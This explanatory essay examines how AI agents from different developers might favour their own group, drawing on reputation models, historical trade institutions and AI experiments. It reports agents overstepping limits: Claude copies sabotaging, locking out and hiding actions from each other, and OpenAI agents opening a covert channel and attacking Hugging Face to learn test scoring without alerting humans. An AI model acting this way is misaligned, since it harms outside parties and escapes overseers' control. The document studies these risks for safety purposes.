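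Whether agents cooperated fully or favoured their own group depended on the norm they used to judge each other. Where agents never helped outsiders, their group had a double standard under which it was bad to refuse an insider with a good reputation but fine to refuse an outsider with one. When Masuda made everyone judge every case by the same norm, favouritism was no longer stable. Agents helped either everybody or nobody, and helping nobody is possible under any norm.

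Two norms could support full cooperation. Under both, it is wrong to refuse help to someone with a good reputation but acceptable to refuse it to someone with a bad one. They differ only on whether helping someone with a bad reputation is good or bad. Group members have a reason to enforce such a norm on one another, a form of in-group policing, because anyone who refuses to help outsiders damages the whole group's reputation.

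Masuda concludes that if the norm permits favouritism, persuading individuals to be more generous to outsiders will not have a lasting effect. For AI agents, that suggests writing one standard of conduct into the platform's rules, since leaving each agent to apply its own looks risky. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) tested how language models rate people who help or refuse others. It found that nearly all the models' ratings varied with gender and with the cultural background that names implied, and that the context of the interaction mattered even more. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sometimes approved of people who had refused to help someone with a good reputation, and a simulated population that used its judgements cooperated little. Newer models may be more consistent, and the study used people's names rather than developers' names, but Masuda's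 result gives reason to worry about double standards of this kind.

In his model, too much mixing can also undermine cooperation, which usually requires that the benefit *b*, multiplied by the share of meetings within the group, exceed the cost *c*. If *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, more than a third of meetings must be with insiders. An agent that stops helping saves *c* each time, but only insiders hold it personally responsible, because outsiders see only its group's name, which one member cannot change. By contrast, Whitaker and colleagues found that prejudice was lowest when nearly all meetings were with outsiders, but their agents could see every outsider's individual record. So the right amount of mixing seems to depend on whether outsiders can see an agent's individual record.

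### Why copying outsiders helps

Stewart and Raihani (2022), in *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping*, explain more exactly what out-group learning contributes. Their agents respond to a group's average behaviour. If *k* of the *n* members of a group that an agent deals with helped it in the last round, it helps each of them in the next round with probability

*p* = *r* + *s* × *k*/*n*

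where *r* is how often it helps a group that gave it nothing, and *s* is how strongly it responds to help. In a fully cooperative population, *r* and *s* add up to 1.

In a group of ten, with *r* at 0.1 and *s* at 0.9, the agent helps every member if all ten helped. If one refused, it helps each of them with probability 0.91. All ten lose the same small amount of help, but only the refuser has kept what it would have given up by helping. The refuser therefore always looks more successful than its colleagues, and those who copy only within the group will copy it. They can see the damage only by comparing themselves with other groups, whose members still help each other and earn more.

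Stewart and Raihani measure how well cooperation resists such refusers. For groups that are not very small, this robustness is roughly

*ρ* ≈ ½ × (*Gα*/*n*²) × (*b*/*c* − 1)

where *G* is the number of groups and *α* the rate at which agents copy outsiders. If nobody copies outsiders, *α* is zero and so is robustness. Doubling the number of group members that each agent deals with cuts robustness to a quarter. When help was worth 20 times its cost, agents helped outsiders more often than not as long as they dealt with no more than about 50 members of each group. When it was worth five times its cost, the limit was about ten. What matters here is how many members a given agent actually deals with, so a developer's agents could number in the millions without weakening cooperation, provided that each outsider met only a few.

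The formula also shows why hard times are dangerous. If the value of help falls from five times what the helper gives up to two and a half times, the last term falls from 4 to 1.5, and robustness falls by more than 60 percent. Stewart and Raihani found that such a shock could lead agents that had mostly helped outsiders to mostly refuse them. The risk was greatest where agents knew many partners individually and had come to lump outsiders into a few large groups. Agents that looked cooperative before the shock had often already become pessimistic, meaning that they helped outsiders less than outsiders helped them at a given level of cooperation.

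Agents in this model lump others together to save the effort of remembering each one, and they stop when remembering individuals takes little enough effort. Software can look up an individual's record with little computation, so AI agents have an advantage over people if their platform keeps the records and their prompts include them.

### When mixing makes refusal costly

A simple calculation, which does not come from any of these papers, separates the effect of meeting outsiders from the effect of being seen. Let *m* be the out-group interaction rate. (The donation-game example in the introduction used *q* for this, but here *q* has the meaning that is usual in work on reputation, the chance that a partner knows an agent's record.)

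Imagine a population in which everybody helps everybody, except that outsiders refuse any agent they know to have refused outsiders. One agent considers refusing all outsiders. At each out-group meeting, it saves *c* by not helping. It also loses *b* with probability *q*, because the other agent may know its record and refuse in return. Over *N* meetings, it saves *Nmc* and loses *Nmqb*. Refusing is a bad deal if

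*Nmqb* > *Nmc*, or *q* > *c*/*b*.

How often an agent meets outsiders does not affect whether it gains by refusing to help them, because more meetings increase what it saves and what it loses in proportion. With *b* at 3 and *c* at 1, the agent gains by refusing if fewer than a third of partners know about it, whether outsiders make up 5 percent of its meetings or 95 percent. Masuda notes that the condition for helping, *bq* > *c*, is also common in models of reputation that have no groups.

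Mixing does matter if the meetings themselves make an agent's record visible. Suppose partners can look up an agent's last 20 meetings, but each out-group meeting has only a 10 percent chance of being recorded. The chance that at least one refusal is on record is then 1 − 0.9^(20*m*).

| Out-group meetings in the last 20 | *m* | *q* | Gain from refusing, per out-group meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.70 |
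| 2 | 0.10 | 0.19 | +0.43 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.65 | −0.95 |

Refusing stops being advantageous when *m* reaches about 0.19, or roughly four out-group meetings in 20. Better records lower this threshold, so if half of out-group meetings were recorded, one in 20 would be enough. If only 1 percent were recorded, no amount of mixing would be enough, because *q* would reach only 0.18 even if all 20 meetings were with the out-group. A platform operator that can log every meeting may therefore do better by publishing the records than by changing who meets whom.

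The records must also reach the other groups. Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, found that favouritism can arise when each group shares reputations only among its own members. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) summarises a model by Kessinger and colleagues in which cooperation can collapse for the same reason. Developers would recreate this situation if each kept its own private ratings of other developers' agents.

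The calculation applies only to preventing a split. In a population that is already divided, an agent that starts helping outsiders loses *c* each time and gets nothing back until others do the same, however good the records are. Whitaker and colleagues found the same difficulty when they started with a population in which every agent was prejudiced.

### What the models assume and leave out

All the models in which strategies evolve are built on the assumption that strategies spread by succeeding. The best test so far with language models had ambiguous results. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Vallinder and Hughes had language-model agents play a version of the donation game for ten generations. The top half of each generation survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Cooperation increased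 among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, did not reliably increase among Gemini 1.5 agents, and declined among GPT-4o agents.

The rules were the same each time, so the underlying model mattered at least as much as selection for success. Selection may not have caused the changes. A model that tends to write slightly more generous strategies each time it revises one would become more cooperative without selection. Vallinder and Hughes did not include a comparison in which survival was independent of success, which is needed to rule this out. If the underlying models' tendencies matter more than selection, changing whom agents copy will have less effect than the simulations suggest.

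Evolution in these simulations is also slow. Whitaker and colleagues' agents could play up to 50 million games before prejudice became widespread. A busy platform might host that many interactions, but developers replace their models every few months. A new model could undo what the old one had learned or bring in a bias that nobody selected.

Whitaker and colleagues also simplify reputation. Mohan, Verma and Rao (2022), in *Modeling Prejudice and Its Effect on Societal Prosperity*, object that their model gives each agent one level of prejudice towards all outsiders and lets everyone see the same reputations. In Mohan, Verma and Rao's own simulation, prejudice could differ from group to group, and agents relied on personal experience and the opinions of a small circle of insiders. Prejudiced agents still did better than others while the society as a whole became poorer, so the basic result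 does not depend on a single level of prejudice or on shared reputations. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026) points out that models of group reputation typically take the groups as given. An AI agent, however, has a developer, a principal and perhaps a team, and could use any of them to decide who counts as an outsider.

Researchers have tested few of these models against real data. De and colleagues compared the 50 US states and found that people in states with more newcomers were less likely to agree that Americans should always buy American products (correlation −0.65). That fits their simulation, but such states differ from others in many ways besides mobility.

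Most of this work uses the donation game, so it provides little evidence about sabotage. *Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025) is an exception. It uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Patra and colleagues call players spiteful if they offer little and demand a lot, which hurts their partners and often themselves. Prejudiced players made better offers to their own kind and worse ones to others. As the researchers increased this adjustment, spite rose abruptly and became the dominant behaviour once the adjustment reached half the difference between a high and a low offer. If agents behave similarly, an operator could see mild favouritism grow for some time without any spite, then see a lot of spite at once.

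Changing who meets and who copies whom can help agents reach and keep an outcome that is good for all of them, such as universal helping in the donation game. But when two agents' principals want the same contract, one principal's gain is the other's loss, and neither more meetings nor better records would give the agents a reason to help each other win it.

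## The case for fixing incentives and making groups answer for their members

People who favour starting with incentives think most hostility begins with conflicting interests, such as two principals wanting the same contract, or with groups that face no consequences when their members wrong outsiders. Social psychologists call the first half of this view realistic conflict theory. It holds that groups become hostile when each can gain only if the other loses, as with jobs, land or prizes, and friendlier when they need each other. Sherif, its best-known defender, used it to explain why shared tasks reduced hostility at Robbers Cave and shared meals did not.

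Conflicting interests are neither necessary for favouritism nor sufficient for hostility. Tajfel's teenagers favoured their own group when there was nothing to fight over, and the boys at the 1953 camp competed without becoming enemies. Supporters of the theory can accept this, because their case only requires that conflicting interests make hostility much more likely. They can add that a platform operator will often find it easier to change a task than to remove a bias.

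### Three copies of Claude with incompatible tasks

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on agents with clashing instructions. In each run, the researchers started three copies of the same Claude model on separate virtual machines (simulated computers). They told one copy to rewrite a program in Rust, another to rewrite the same program in Go, and the third to rewrite it in TypeScript. The program ran on a fourth machine. At first, none of the agents knew that the others existed. The researchers watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each model.

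Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own, and their methods grew more aggressive. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the system and disguised what they were doing. One agent reasoned that a lockout might harm "real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the system unusable.

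Each run ended in one of four ways: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the fight was still going on when time ran out. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours, but in some Mythos runs, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and making peace.

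Agents that reached a truce had often worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions rather than simply being hostile. Many apologised in notes attached to the code, removed their harmful programs and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest. In one, the Rust agent privately expected Rust to win on the measures it had in mind, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents conceded. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that two of the three users in such a run never got what they had asked for, which an operator that counted only truces would miss.

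The agents fought even though all three in a run were copies of one model and nobody had sorted them into teams. Checking their three instructions against each other before the work started would have prevented the fighting, whereas friendlier relations between developers would not have.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how often such fights happen. According to the commentary, the researchers chose the conflicting tasks and gave the agents full control of the shared system, two conditions that rarely occur together in normal use. Anthropic says a real deployment inspired the design, but gives no details. It also did not report runs in which the three tasks were compatible. The closest comparison is another Anthropic experiment, in which 45 copies of a model searched for security flaws in the same software. The copies built tools, specialised and reviewed each other's findings, but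 they also had a shared forum from the start, so the compatible goal may not explain why this experiment went better.

The differences between models also count against the view that incentives alone explain the conflict. Every model faced the same clashing tasks, but some usually fought to the end and one almost always made peace. The clashing tasks seem to explain why the fights began, but the model's own tendencies strongly influenced how they ended.

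### Indian ports where Hindus and Muslims needed each other

Besides removing clashes, an operator can arrange the work so that groups lose something if they drive each other away. The best historical evidence comes from *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (Jha, 2013), which compares towns in South Asia.

From about the 8th century to the 17th, Muslims dominated India's sea trade with the Middle East. Pilgrimages such as the Hajj, the journey to Mecca, created enormous markets along routes that were open to Muslims and largely closed to Hindus. Hindus and Muslims in the ports therefore each supplied things the other group could not easily provide.

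Jha argues that this kept the peace because it met two conditions. First, Hindus could neither copy the Muslims' trading network nor take it by force. Local merchants could copy a long overland route, by contrast, one short stretch at a time. Second, both groups shared the gains. Any Muslim could follow the pilgrims and start trading, so competition among Muslim merchants kept their profits down and gave Hindus better terms. When a small minority keeps most of the profit, as some trading minorities have elsewhere, its wealth can make it a target.

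Between 1850 and 1950, towns that had been medieval ports were five times less prone to Hindu-Muslim riots than other towns, even though Europeans had broken the Muslims' hold on the trade two centuries earlier and the ports were poorer and more mixed than similar towns. From 1950 to 1995 they were still only half as prone to riots. Muslim merchants might have picked tolerant towns, so Jha looked separately at places that became ports because they had natural harbours, and found a similar reduction.

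Away from the ports, Hindu and Muslim craftsmen were more likely to compete for the same patrons. Among these towns, those with a history of skilled crafts had more violence in later centuries. This suggests that living side by side is not enough to prevent violence if the groups are rivals. But it does not show that incentives can replace friendly contact, because trade brings both. Jha found that the ports developed joint organisations and more trust between the groups, which outlasted the trade.

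AI developers would struggle to meet the first condition because they copy each other's advances quickly. If Claude agents are valuable to others only because they are better at some kind of coding, they may lose that value within months. An agent is harder to replace if its principal has something that rivals cannot copy, such as a delivery network.

### Feuds and in-group policing

Even agents that need outsiders can gain by cheating one of them, particularly if the victim cannot tell who did it. In 1996, the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin published a model of this problem to explain why neighbouring ethnic groups usually live in peace.

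People in the model meet at random, sometimes within their group and sometimes across groups, and each can cooperate or cheat. Members of a group know how their own people have behaved, because they have acquaintances in common and they gossip. They know much less about outsiders. The victim of a cheat from the other group may recognise the group from a name or an accent without knowing who the person is, and so cannot punish that person later. Fearon and Laitin found two ways to keep the peace anyway:

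- A spiral. The victim's group retaliates against anyone in the culprit's group, that group hits back, and cooperation between the groups collapses. Everybody expects this, so nobody wants to start it.
- In-group policing. The victim's group does nothing, because it expects the culprit's own group to find and punish the culprit.

A small example, simpler than their model, shows how many points agents lose to each of these. Ten Blue and ten Gold agents play the donation game, in which an agent can give up 1 point to give another agent 3. In each round, every agent meets one agent from the other group and one from its own. All of them help until one Blue agent refuses to help a Gold agent and saves 1 point.

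Under the spiral, the two groups refuse to help each other for the whole next round. Under policing, the culprit's next Blue partner refuses to help it, and the culprit must still help that partner to regain its good standing.

| Effect of the punishment | Spiral | In-group policing |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit | −2 | −3 |
| The other 19 agents together | −38 | +1 |
| Total | −40 | −2 |

Under both punishments, the culprit loses more than the point it saved, so both deter it. But the total loss from the spiral is 20 times as large, and almost all of it falls on innocent agents.

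This matters because agents make mistakes. If no agent ever refused, nobody would have to carry out either threat. But if each agent wrongly refuses an outsider 1 percent of the time, at least one of the 20 will do so in 18 percent of peaceful rounds (1 − 0.99^20), and the groups will spend about 15 percent of all rounds feuding. With 100 agents on each side, that rises to about 46 percent. Under policing, each mistake still loses only 2 points, however large the groups are. The spiral is therefore a poor choice for AI developers with thousands of agents on a platform.

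The two arrangements also fail under different conditions. In a spiral, agents lose outsiders' help, so the threat of one deters nobody if the groups seldom meet. Under policing, the culprit loses its own group's help, so policing fails if the culprit rarely deals with its group or can easily leave it. Policing also fails if the group cannot find out what its members did to outsiders, or does not care. Once outsiders stop believing that the group will punish culprits, they have few options besides retaliation.

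### Medieval towns that answered for their merchants

A group may well prefer to protect its own members. But the economic historian Avner Greif writes in *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis* that many towns in medieval Europe had a strong reason not to.

Merchants from distant cities lent each other money and bought goods for later delivery, although no impartial court could reach across Europe to enforce their contracts. A borrower could take a loan in Florence, go home to Pisa and never come back. The remedy was what Greif calls the community responsibility system:

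1. The lender complained to the Florentine court, which checked the claim.
2. If the claim was good, the court seized the goods of any Pisan merchants in Florence and demanded compensation from Pisa.
3. Pisa's court checked the claim too. If it agreed, it fined the borrower and paid Florence.
4. Florence paid the lender and gave the other Pisans their goods back.

If Pisa refused, trade between the cities stopped for a time.

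As an invented example, suppose the borrower owes 110 florins and each city spends 5 on the dispute. Pisa pays Florence 115 and fines the borrower 120, so he ends up 10 florins worse off than if he had repaid. In Greif's model, Pisa does this as long as its future trade with Florence and the seized goods are worth more than the whole cost of the dispute. Florence must also gain more from future lending than from keeping everything it has seized. Both courts can be thoroughly biased towards their own citizens and still treat foreigners fairly, because their citizens benefit from the trade.

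The system also works on a merchant making his last voyage. He will never need another loan, so threatening to refuse him one is useless. But his town expects to keep trading after he retires, and it can still fine him.

Greif has plenty of evidence that towns used the system. Of the 44 surviving commercial treaties that Florence made up to 1300, 33 mention it. So do 59 of the 139 letters on economic matters in the correspondence of London's mayor from 1324 to 1333. Late in the 13th century, the king of France replaced the system at the Champagne fairs with royal officials, but in 1326 a later king decided that this had driven trade away and restored the system.

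Edwards and Ogilvie dispute another of Greif's historical cases. Greif thinks the Maghribi traders enforced contracts through a private coalition, but Edwards and Ogilvie argue that no such coalition existed and that the traders used ordinary legal procedures. Their criticism is a reason for some caution about Greif's readings of history, though it does not concern the treaties and charters behind the community responsibility system.

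Greif thinks the system helped to destroy itself by increasing trade. As towns grew, merchants found it easier to lie about where they came from. At the fair of St. Ives in 1275, a court held some Leicester merchants liable for Thomas Coventry's debt, and they swore he had never been one of them. Coventry soon turned up, admitted he was from Leicester and sued his accusers for damages.

More trade also meant more disputes, and the losses fell on people who gained little from the system. Rich merchants could borrow on their own reputations, but they had the most goods abroad for foreign courts to seize. Large cities tried to leave the system early. From the 1130s, Londoners were exempt from having their goods seized for each other's debts, although London could still seize other people's goods. In 1279, Florence, Venice, Genoa and most cities in several other regions of Italy agreed to abolish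 the system.

England abolished group responsibility for debts in 1275, before it had a good replacement. According to a statute of 1283, merchants were becoming poor because they had no quick way to recover debts. Individual responsibility, backed by royal courts, took decades to work well. In Germany, where no central ruler could provide such courts, merchants hired feudal lords to force towns to pay. Nuremberg alone was involved in at least 200 feuds between 1404 and 1438.

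### Whether a developer could answer for its agents

An AI agent may exist for a single task, so, like a merchant on his last voyage, it may have no future dealings to protect. Its developer lasts longer, has money and a reputation, and can change how all its agents behave. If developers had to compensate outsiders for their agents' misconduct, they would have a reason to prevent it even when an individual agent had nothing to lose.

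A developer is in some ways better suited to this role than a town was, because copies of one model tend to act alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of a shared project the same name. One agent's misconduct is therefore better evidence about its fellow agents than one Pisan's unpaid debt was about other Pisans. But punishing a single copy achieves little, because the next one may well do the same. The developer would have to change the model, its instructions or its permissions. Outsiders may also respond to milder steps, since there is some evidence that a reprimand from the offender's own group repairs trust among AI agents.

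The analogy is weakest where the developer did not cause the harm. A medieval merchant usually traded for himself or his firm, whereas an agent follows its principal's instructions. In the experiment with three copies of Claude, all the agents had the same developer, so making developers liable to each other would have changed nothing. The people who wrote the tasks and granted the permissions could have prevented the fight. In clashes like that, the principal's organisation should probably answer for the agent.

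Membership would also be hard to prove. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it under another name, and its developer could then say with some justification that the agent was never one of its own. The largest developers might seek exemptions for themselves, as London did, while holding smaller ones to the rule. Greif also found no sign that towns used the system when one party had wide discretion, because courts could not easily tell whether that party had cheated. It is easy to verify that a debt is unpaid, but often harder to tell whether an agent deliberately misled its counterpart or just negotiated badly.

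One moral objection to collective liability is that it punishes people who have done nothing wrong. As early as 1155, students in Bologna were asking for immunity from seizure for debts that were not theirs. In 1296, some Florentine merchants who needed to pass through Bologna offered to pay a toll to settle a dispute in which they probably had no part. Defenders of the system can reply that it works because innocent merchants will press their own court to deal with the culprit. That is a fair answer for a merchant with influence in his town, but a poor one for a small shop that uses DeepSeek's agents and has no say in how DeepSeek trains them. If a platform fined the developer and left its other agents free to trade, more of the burden would fall on somebody who could do something about the problem.

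Collective liability may also deepen divisions between groups. It gives every agent a reason to check who developed another agent, and it can turn a quarrel between two agents into one between two companies. Medieval merchants from the same town travelled together, lodged together and witnessed each other's contracts, partly so that strangers would know whom to hold responsible. Among agents, one mistaken refusal could then spread, as it did in Montrey and Shultz's simulation. In-group policing carries less of this risk than retaliation, because outsiders don't punish innocent members of the culprit's group.

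Fearon and Laitin's problem arises because victims cannot identify individual outsiders. A platform can largely remove it by giving every agent a lasting identity and a public record. An operator can then hold the individual agent and its principal responsible first, and turn to the developer when the fault lies in the model or when nobody else can pay. What happened in England after 1275 is a reason to keep group responsibility until such records exist.

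## The case for limiting ties between groups

The first three positions aim for more cooperation between agents from different developers. People who would limit ties worry about what the agents might then cooperate on. Agents that readily help each other can also help each other cheat, and even if they stop distinguishing between developers, they might still distinguish between AI and people.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

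In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills by giving tasks to tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. Some found a way to leave each other notes on an internal server. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the attackers hoped to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI.

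The agents were soon writing about their "peers", the "team", the "collective" and the "swarm", although nobody had told them they were a group. Some put the group ahead of their own tasks. Long-running agents recruited others for experiments that would probably make the volunteers fail. One volunteer reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." When it later tried to delay, another agent told it the results would save hundreds of others and asked it to honour its commitment, and it apparently went ahead.

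*When Models Identify as a Swarm*, a blog post about the incident, suggests that agents that called themselves a swarm may have begun to act like members of one, imitating the others and putting the collective first. A commenter on the post thinks they were just trading favours. There is some evidence for both views. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scoring, which they could use themselves, and only 21 mentioned helping peers, empowering the collective or returning favours. But some agents arranged to send information to the group after their own runs had ended, when nobody could repay them.

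At the height of the attack, more than 90 percent of the agents active on the message board took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". This fits experiments in which agents go along with a majority of their own group.

A few agents dissented. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea, so restraint could also spread among the agents. But Wijk and colleagues found no agent that alerted a human, and only three to six that considered it. Some agents posted their concerns on the message board instead.

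All these agents came from OpenAI. About 95 percent ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the incident is only indirect evidence about ties between developers. It is also unclear how much the group influenced its members. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 22 percent of the test's tasks, but those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents using the board were probably stuck, and Anderson points out that agents already looking for ways to cheat may have been easier to influence.

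OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes this led them to communicate through unapproved channels too. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Training agents to work well with other developers' agents could likewise teach them to collude with those agents. OpenAI concludes that communication between agents creates risks, but not that agents should stop communicating.

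### If the only line left is between AI and people

Gaertner and Dovidio wanted former rivals to see themselves as members of one larger group. For Claude and DeepSeek agents, the most obvious larger group is AI agents, which would leave people as the outsiders.

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* tested how 64 agents treated such outsiders. In one setting, the researchers divided the agents at random into two groups. In another, they put all 64 in one group and told them that the other group was entirely human. Each agent divided points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 columns. Columns below 7 favoured the first recipient, columns above 7 favoured the second, and column 7 treated them equally. In one version, column 7 gave each recipient 12 points, while column 4 gave the first 15 and the second 9. The table shows the average column chosen. Where one recipient was an insider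 and the other an outsider, the insider is the first recipient.

| Outsider's loss for each point the insider gains | Two insiders | Insider and AI outsider | Insider and human outsider | Insider and human outsider, after researchers undermined the belief that the outsider was human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 points | 6.8 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| 1 point | 6.8 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| About half a point | 6.8 | 2.8 | 7.0 | 2.2 |

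The agents favoured insiders over AI outsiders in every version. In the first version, they were also hostile to the outsider. The two columns nearest their average choice took 5 or 9 points from the outsider, even though column 7 would have left both recipients with zero.

When the researchers described the outsiders as human, the bias disappeared. It returned when they deliberately undermined the agents' belief in that description, and in two of the three versions it was stronger than the bias against AI outsiders. The researchers conclude that agents may discriminate against people when they are unsure whether they are dealing with people. But they did not test ordinary uncertainty, such as an agent's doubt about who wrote an email.

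These results are less alarming than they appear, because an agent that no longer believes its counterpart is human may be treating it as another AI outsider. The agents treated people fairly when the distinction between AI and people was clear. The more immediate danger is that agents will mistake people for rival agents. A platform could reduce this risk by verifying who is human.

People could also lose out even if no agent considers who they are. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to choose between two products, two scientific papers or two films. Both options were the same item, described once by a person and once by a language model. When GPT-4 had written the AI description, the models chose it 89 percent of the time for products, 78 percent for papers and 70 percent for films. Human raters, who did not know which description was which,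 chose it 36, 61 and 58 percent of the time.

The five models came from several companies, so a shared preference in prose could give rival developers' agents something in common that excludes people. Laurito and colleagues worry that people who cannot or will not pay for AI writing help would face discrimination, and that people in general could lose their place in an economy run largely by agents. Their evidence is limited because they had only 13 human raters, the models are now old, and the models favored film summaries written by GPT-3.5 no more than people did.

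Language models may also prefer résumés written by the same model, according to hiring research summarised by the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2026). An agent could therefore favour AI writing over human writing and its own model's writing over a rival's.

Nobody has tested whether agents treat people worse once they stop distinguishing between developers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely about hiding from people. They seem to have been more indifferent to people than hostile, but they still harmed Hugging Face.

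### False expectations of fairness

Friendly contact can mislead the weaker side. In *The Irony of Harmony*, Saguy, Tausch, Dovidio and colleagues (2009) assigned people to groups with more or less power, then had the groups meet to discuss either what they had in common or how they differed. Members of the weaker group expected fairer treatment after discussing what they had in common, but the stronger group did not treat them as fairly as they expected. The researchers argue that friendly contact can therefore weaken support for change among the people who would gain from it.

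On a platform, a small developer's agents might have many pleasant dealings with a large developer's agents, note in their memory files that those agents are fair, and stop comparing terms. People could make the same mistake about agents that are always polite. An operator should therefore check what each side gets, since friendly messages are poor evidence of a fair deal. But the study compared two kinds of contact, so it is better evidence for keeping inequalities visible than for keeping groups apart.

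### Boundaries in Switzerland and Yugoslavia

There is some evidence that boundaries help human groups live in peace. *Good Fences* (Rutherford, Harmon and colleagues, 2014) uses a model in which violence is most likely where one group forms a patch a few dozen kilometres across, surrounded by others. Such a group is large enough to impose its customs on public places, but outsiders are close enough to keep breaking them. Violence is less likely where groups are thoroughly mixed, because none can claim the public places, or where they are well separated, because each can run its own affairs.

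The researchers used census data to calculate a risk score for each part of Switzerland, and expected violence where the score was above about 0.3. For Protestants and Catholics, the highest score was 0.57 without political boundaries in the calculation and 0.20 with them. For language groups, including mountains and lakes lowered the highest score from 0.48 to 0.33. The greatest remaining risk was in the north of the canton of Bern, where the Jura mountains only partly separate French and German speakers. This area was also the only part of Switzerland with a history of arson and bombings over language. Part of it became a separate canton in 1979, after a referendum.

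In the former Yugoslavia, the borders of Slovenia and Macedonia largely matched where the ethnic groups lived, and the areas along them stayed peaceful. The borders between Croatia, Bosnia, Serbia and Montenegro did not, and they did little to prevent violence.

The model leaves out history, economics and most of politics. The researchers counted natural barriers between language groups and political ones between religious groups. They based that choice partly on initial analyses, which gave them some room to fit the model to the known outcome. The Swiss may also have drawn good boundaries because they were already willing to compromise. Marginal Revolution's *Why is Switzerland Peaceful?* (2017) would give more of the credit to political decentralisation, which other countries can copy more easily than mountains. The difference between natural and political boundaries matters less on a platform,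 where every boundary is a rule or a permission.

Rutherford and colleagues were most interested in a middle course, in which groups govern themselves within one country and still cooperate. Anthropic's three copies of Claude had no boundaries between them, because they all had to work on one shared program. If each had received its own copy of the program, they would have had little to fight over and could still have exchanged advice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to create boundaries by naming owners for some shared files and letting other agents veto changes, though they sometimes ignored these rules.

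### Outside witnesses, trade and loyalty

One objection is that separation removes the outsiders who might report a group's misconduct. No other developer's agents were on the message board in July, and OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Anderson argues that models that monitor agents should ideally come from a different family, because copies of one model may all go wrong together.

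The investigation illustrates the problem. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the agents' viewpoint uncritically, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them.

The need for outside witnesses is a good reason to let other developers' agents see what a group is doing, but not to make them members. Most agents that found the message board during the attack soon joined in, and nobody knows whether a Claude or Gemini agent would have behaved better. A safer witness would read the group's messages without taking assignments from it. It would also need a way to contact a person, which some of the OpenAI agents thought they lacked.

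Separation can also prevent useful trade, which matters more when the groups have different things to offer. Hindus and Muslims did in the medieval ports Jha studied, and keeping them apart would have ended the trade that helped keep the peace. But agents that all do the same work may gain little from close ties. Anderson cites an Anthropic experiment in which a coordinated swarm found about as many security flaws as agents working alone, once the researchers adjusted for how much text each had processed.

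Agents can trade and treat each other fairly without shared loyalty. A Claude agent can buy from a DeepSeek agent, keep its promises and judge that agent by the same standard as another Claude agent, while still putting its own principal first. Loyalty goes further, as when an agent abandons its principal's task because other agents ask it to, or keeps quiet about their misconduct. To test for fair dealing and loyalty separately, an operator could first check whether an agent accepts a fair offer from another developer's agent, then have the other agent propose something the principal has forbidden and see whether the first agent refuses and reports it.

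OpenAI traces the July collaboration to ordinary training in teamwork, so it may be hard to train agents to deal fairly without also making them loyal to each other. But instructions and safeguards can limit the damage. When OpenAI ran the hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100.

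## Which kinds of contact reduce hostility in field experiments

Whether closer ties between groups are worth their risks depends partly on how far contact reduces hostility. Pettigrew and Tropp found an average reduction in prejudice of 0.43 SD, but most of their studies did not assign contact at random, so part of this effect may reflect tolerant people seeking out more contact. Researchers have since run dozens of randomised trials, in settings from football leagues to army dormitories. Contact usually helps in these trials, but much less than the older studies suggested.

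### How large the average effect is

In 2019, Paluck, Green and Green reviewed the trials that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day later. The average effect across the 27 trials was 0.39 standard deviations, close to Pettigrew and Tropp's figure, and 24 of the trials showed a benefit from contact. But larger trials tended to show smaller effects, and the average was only 0.016 standard deviations in the three trials whose analysis plans were written in advance.

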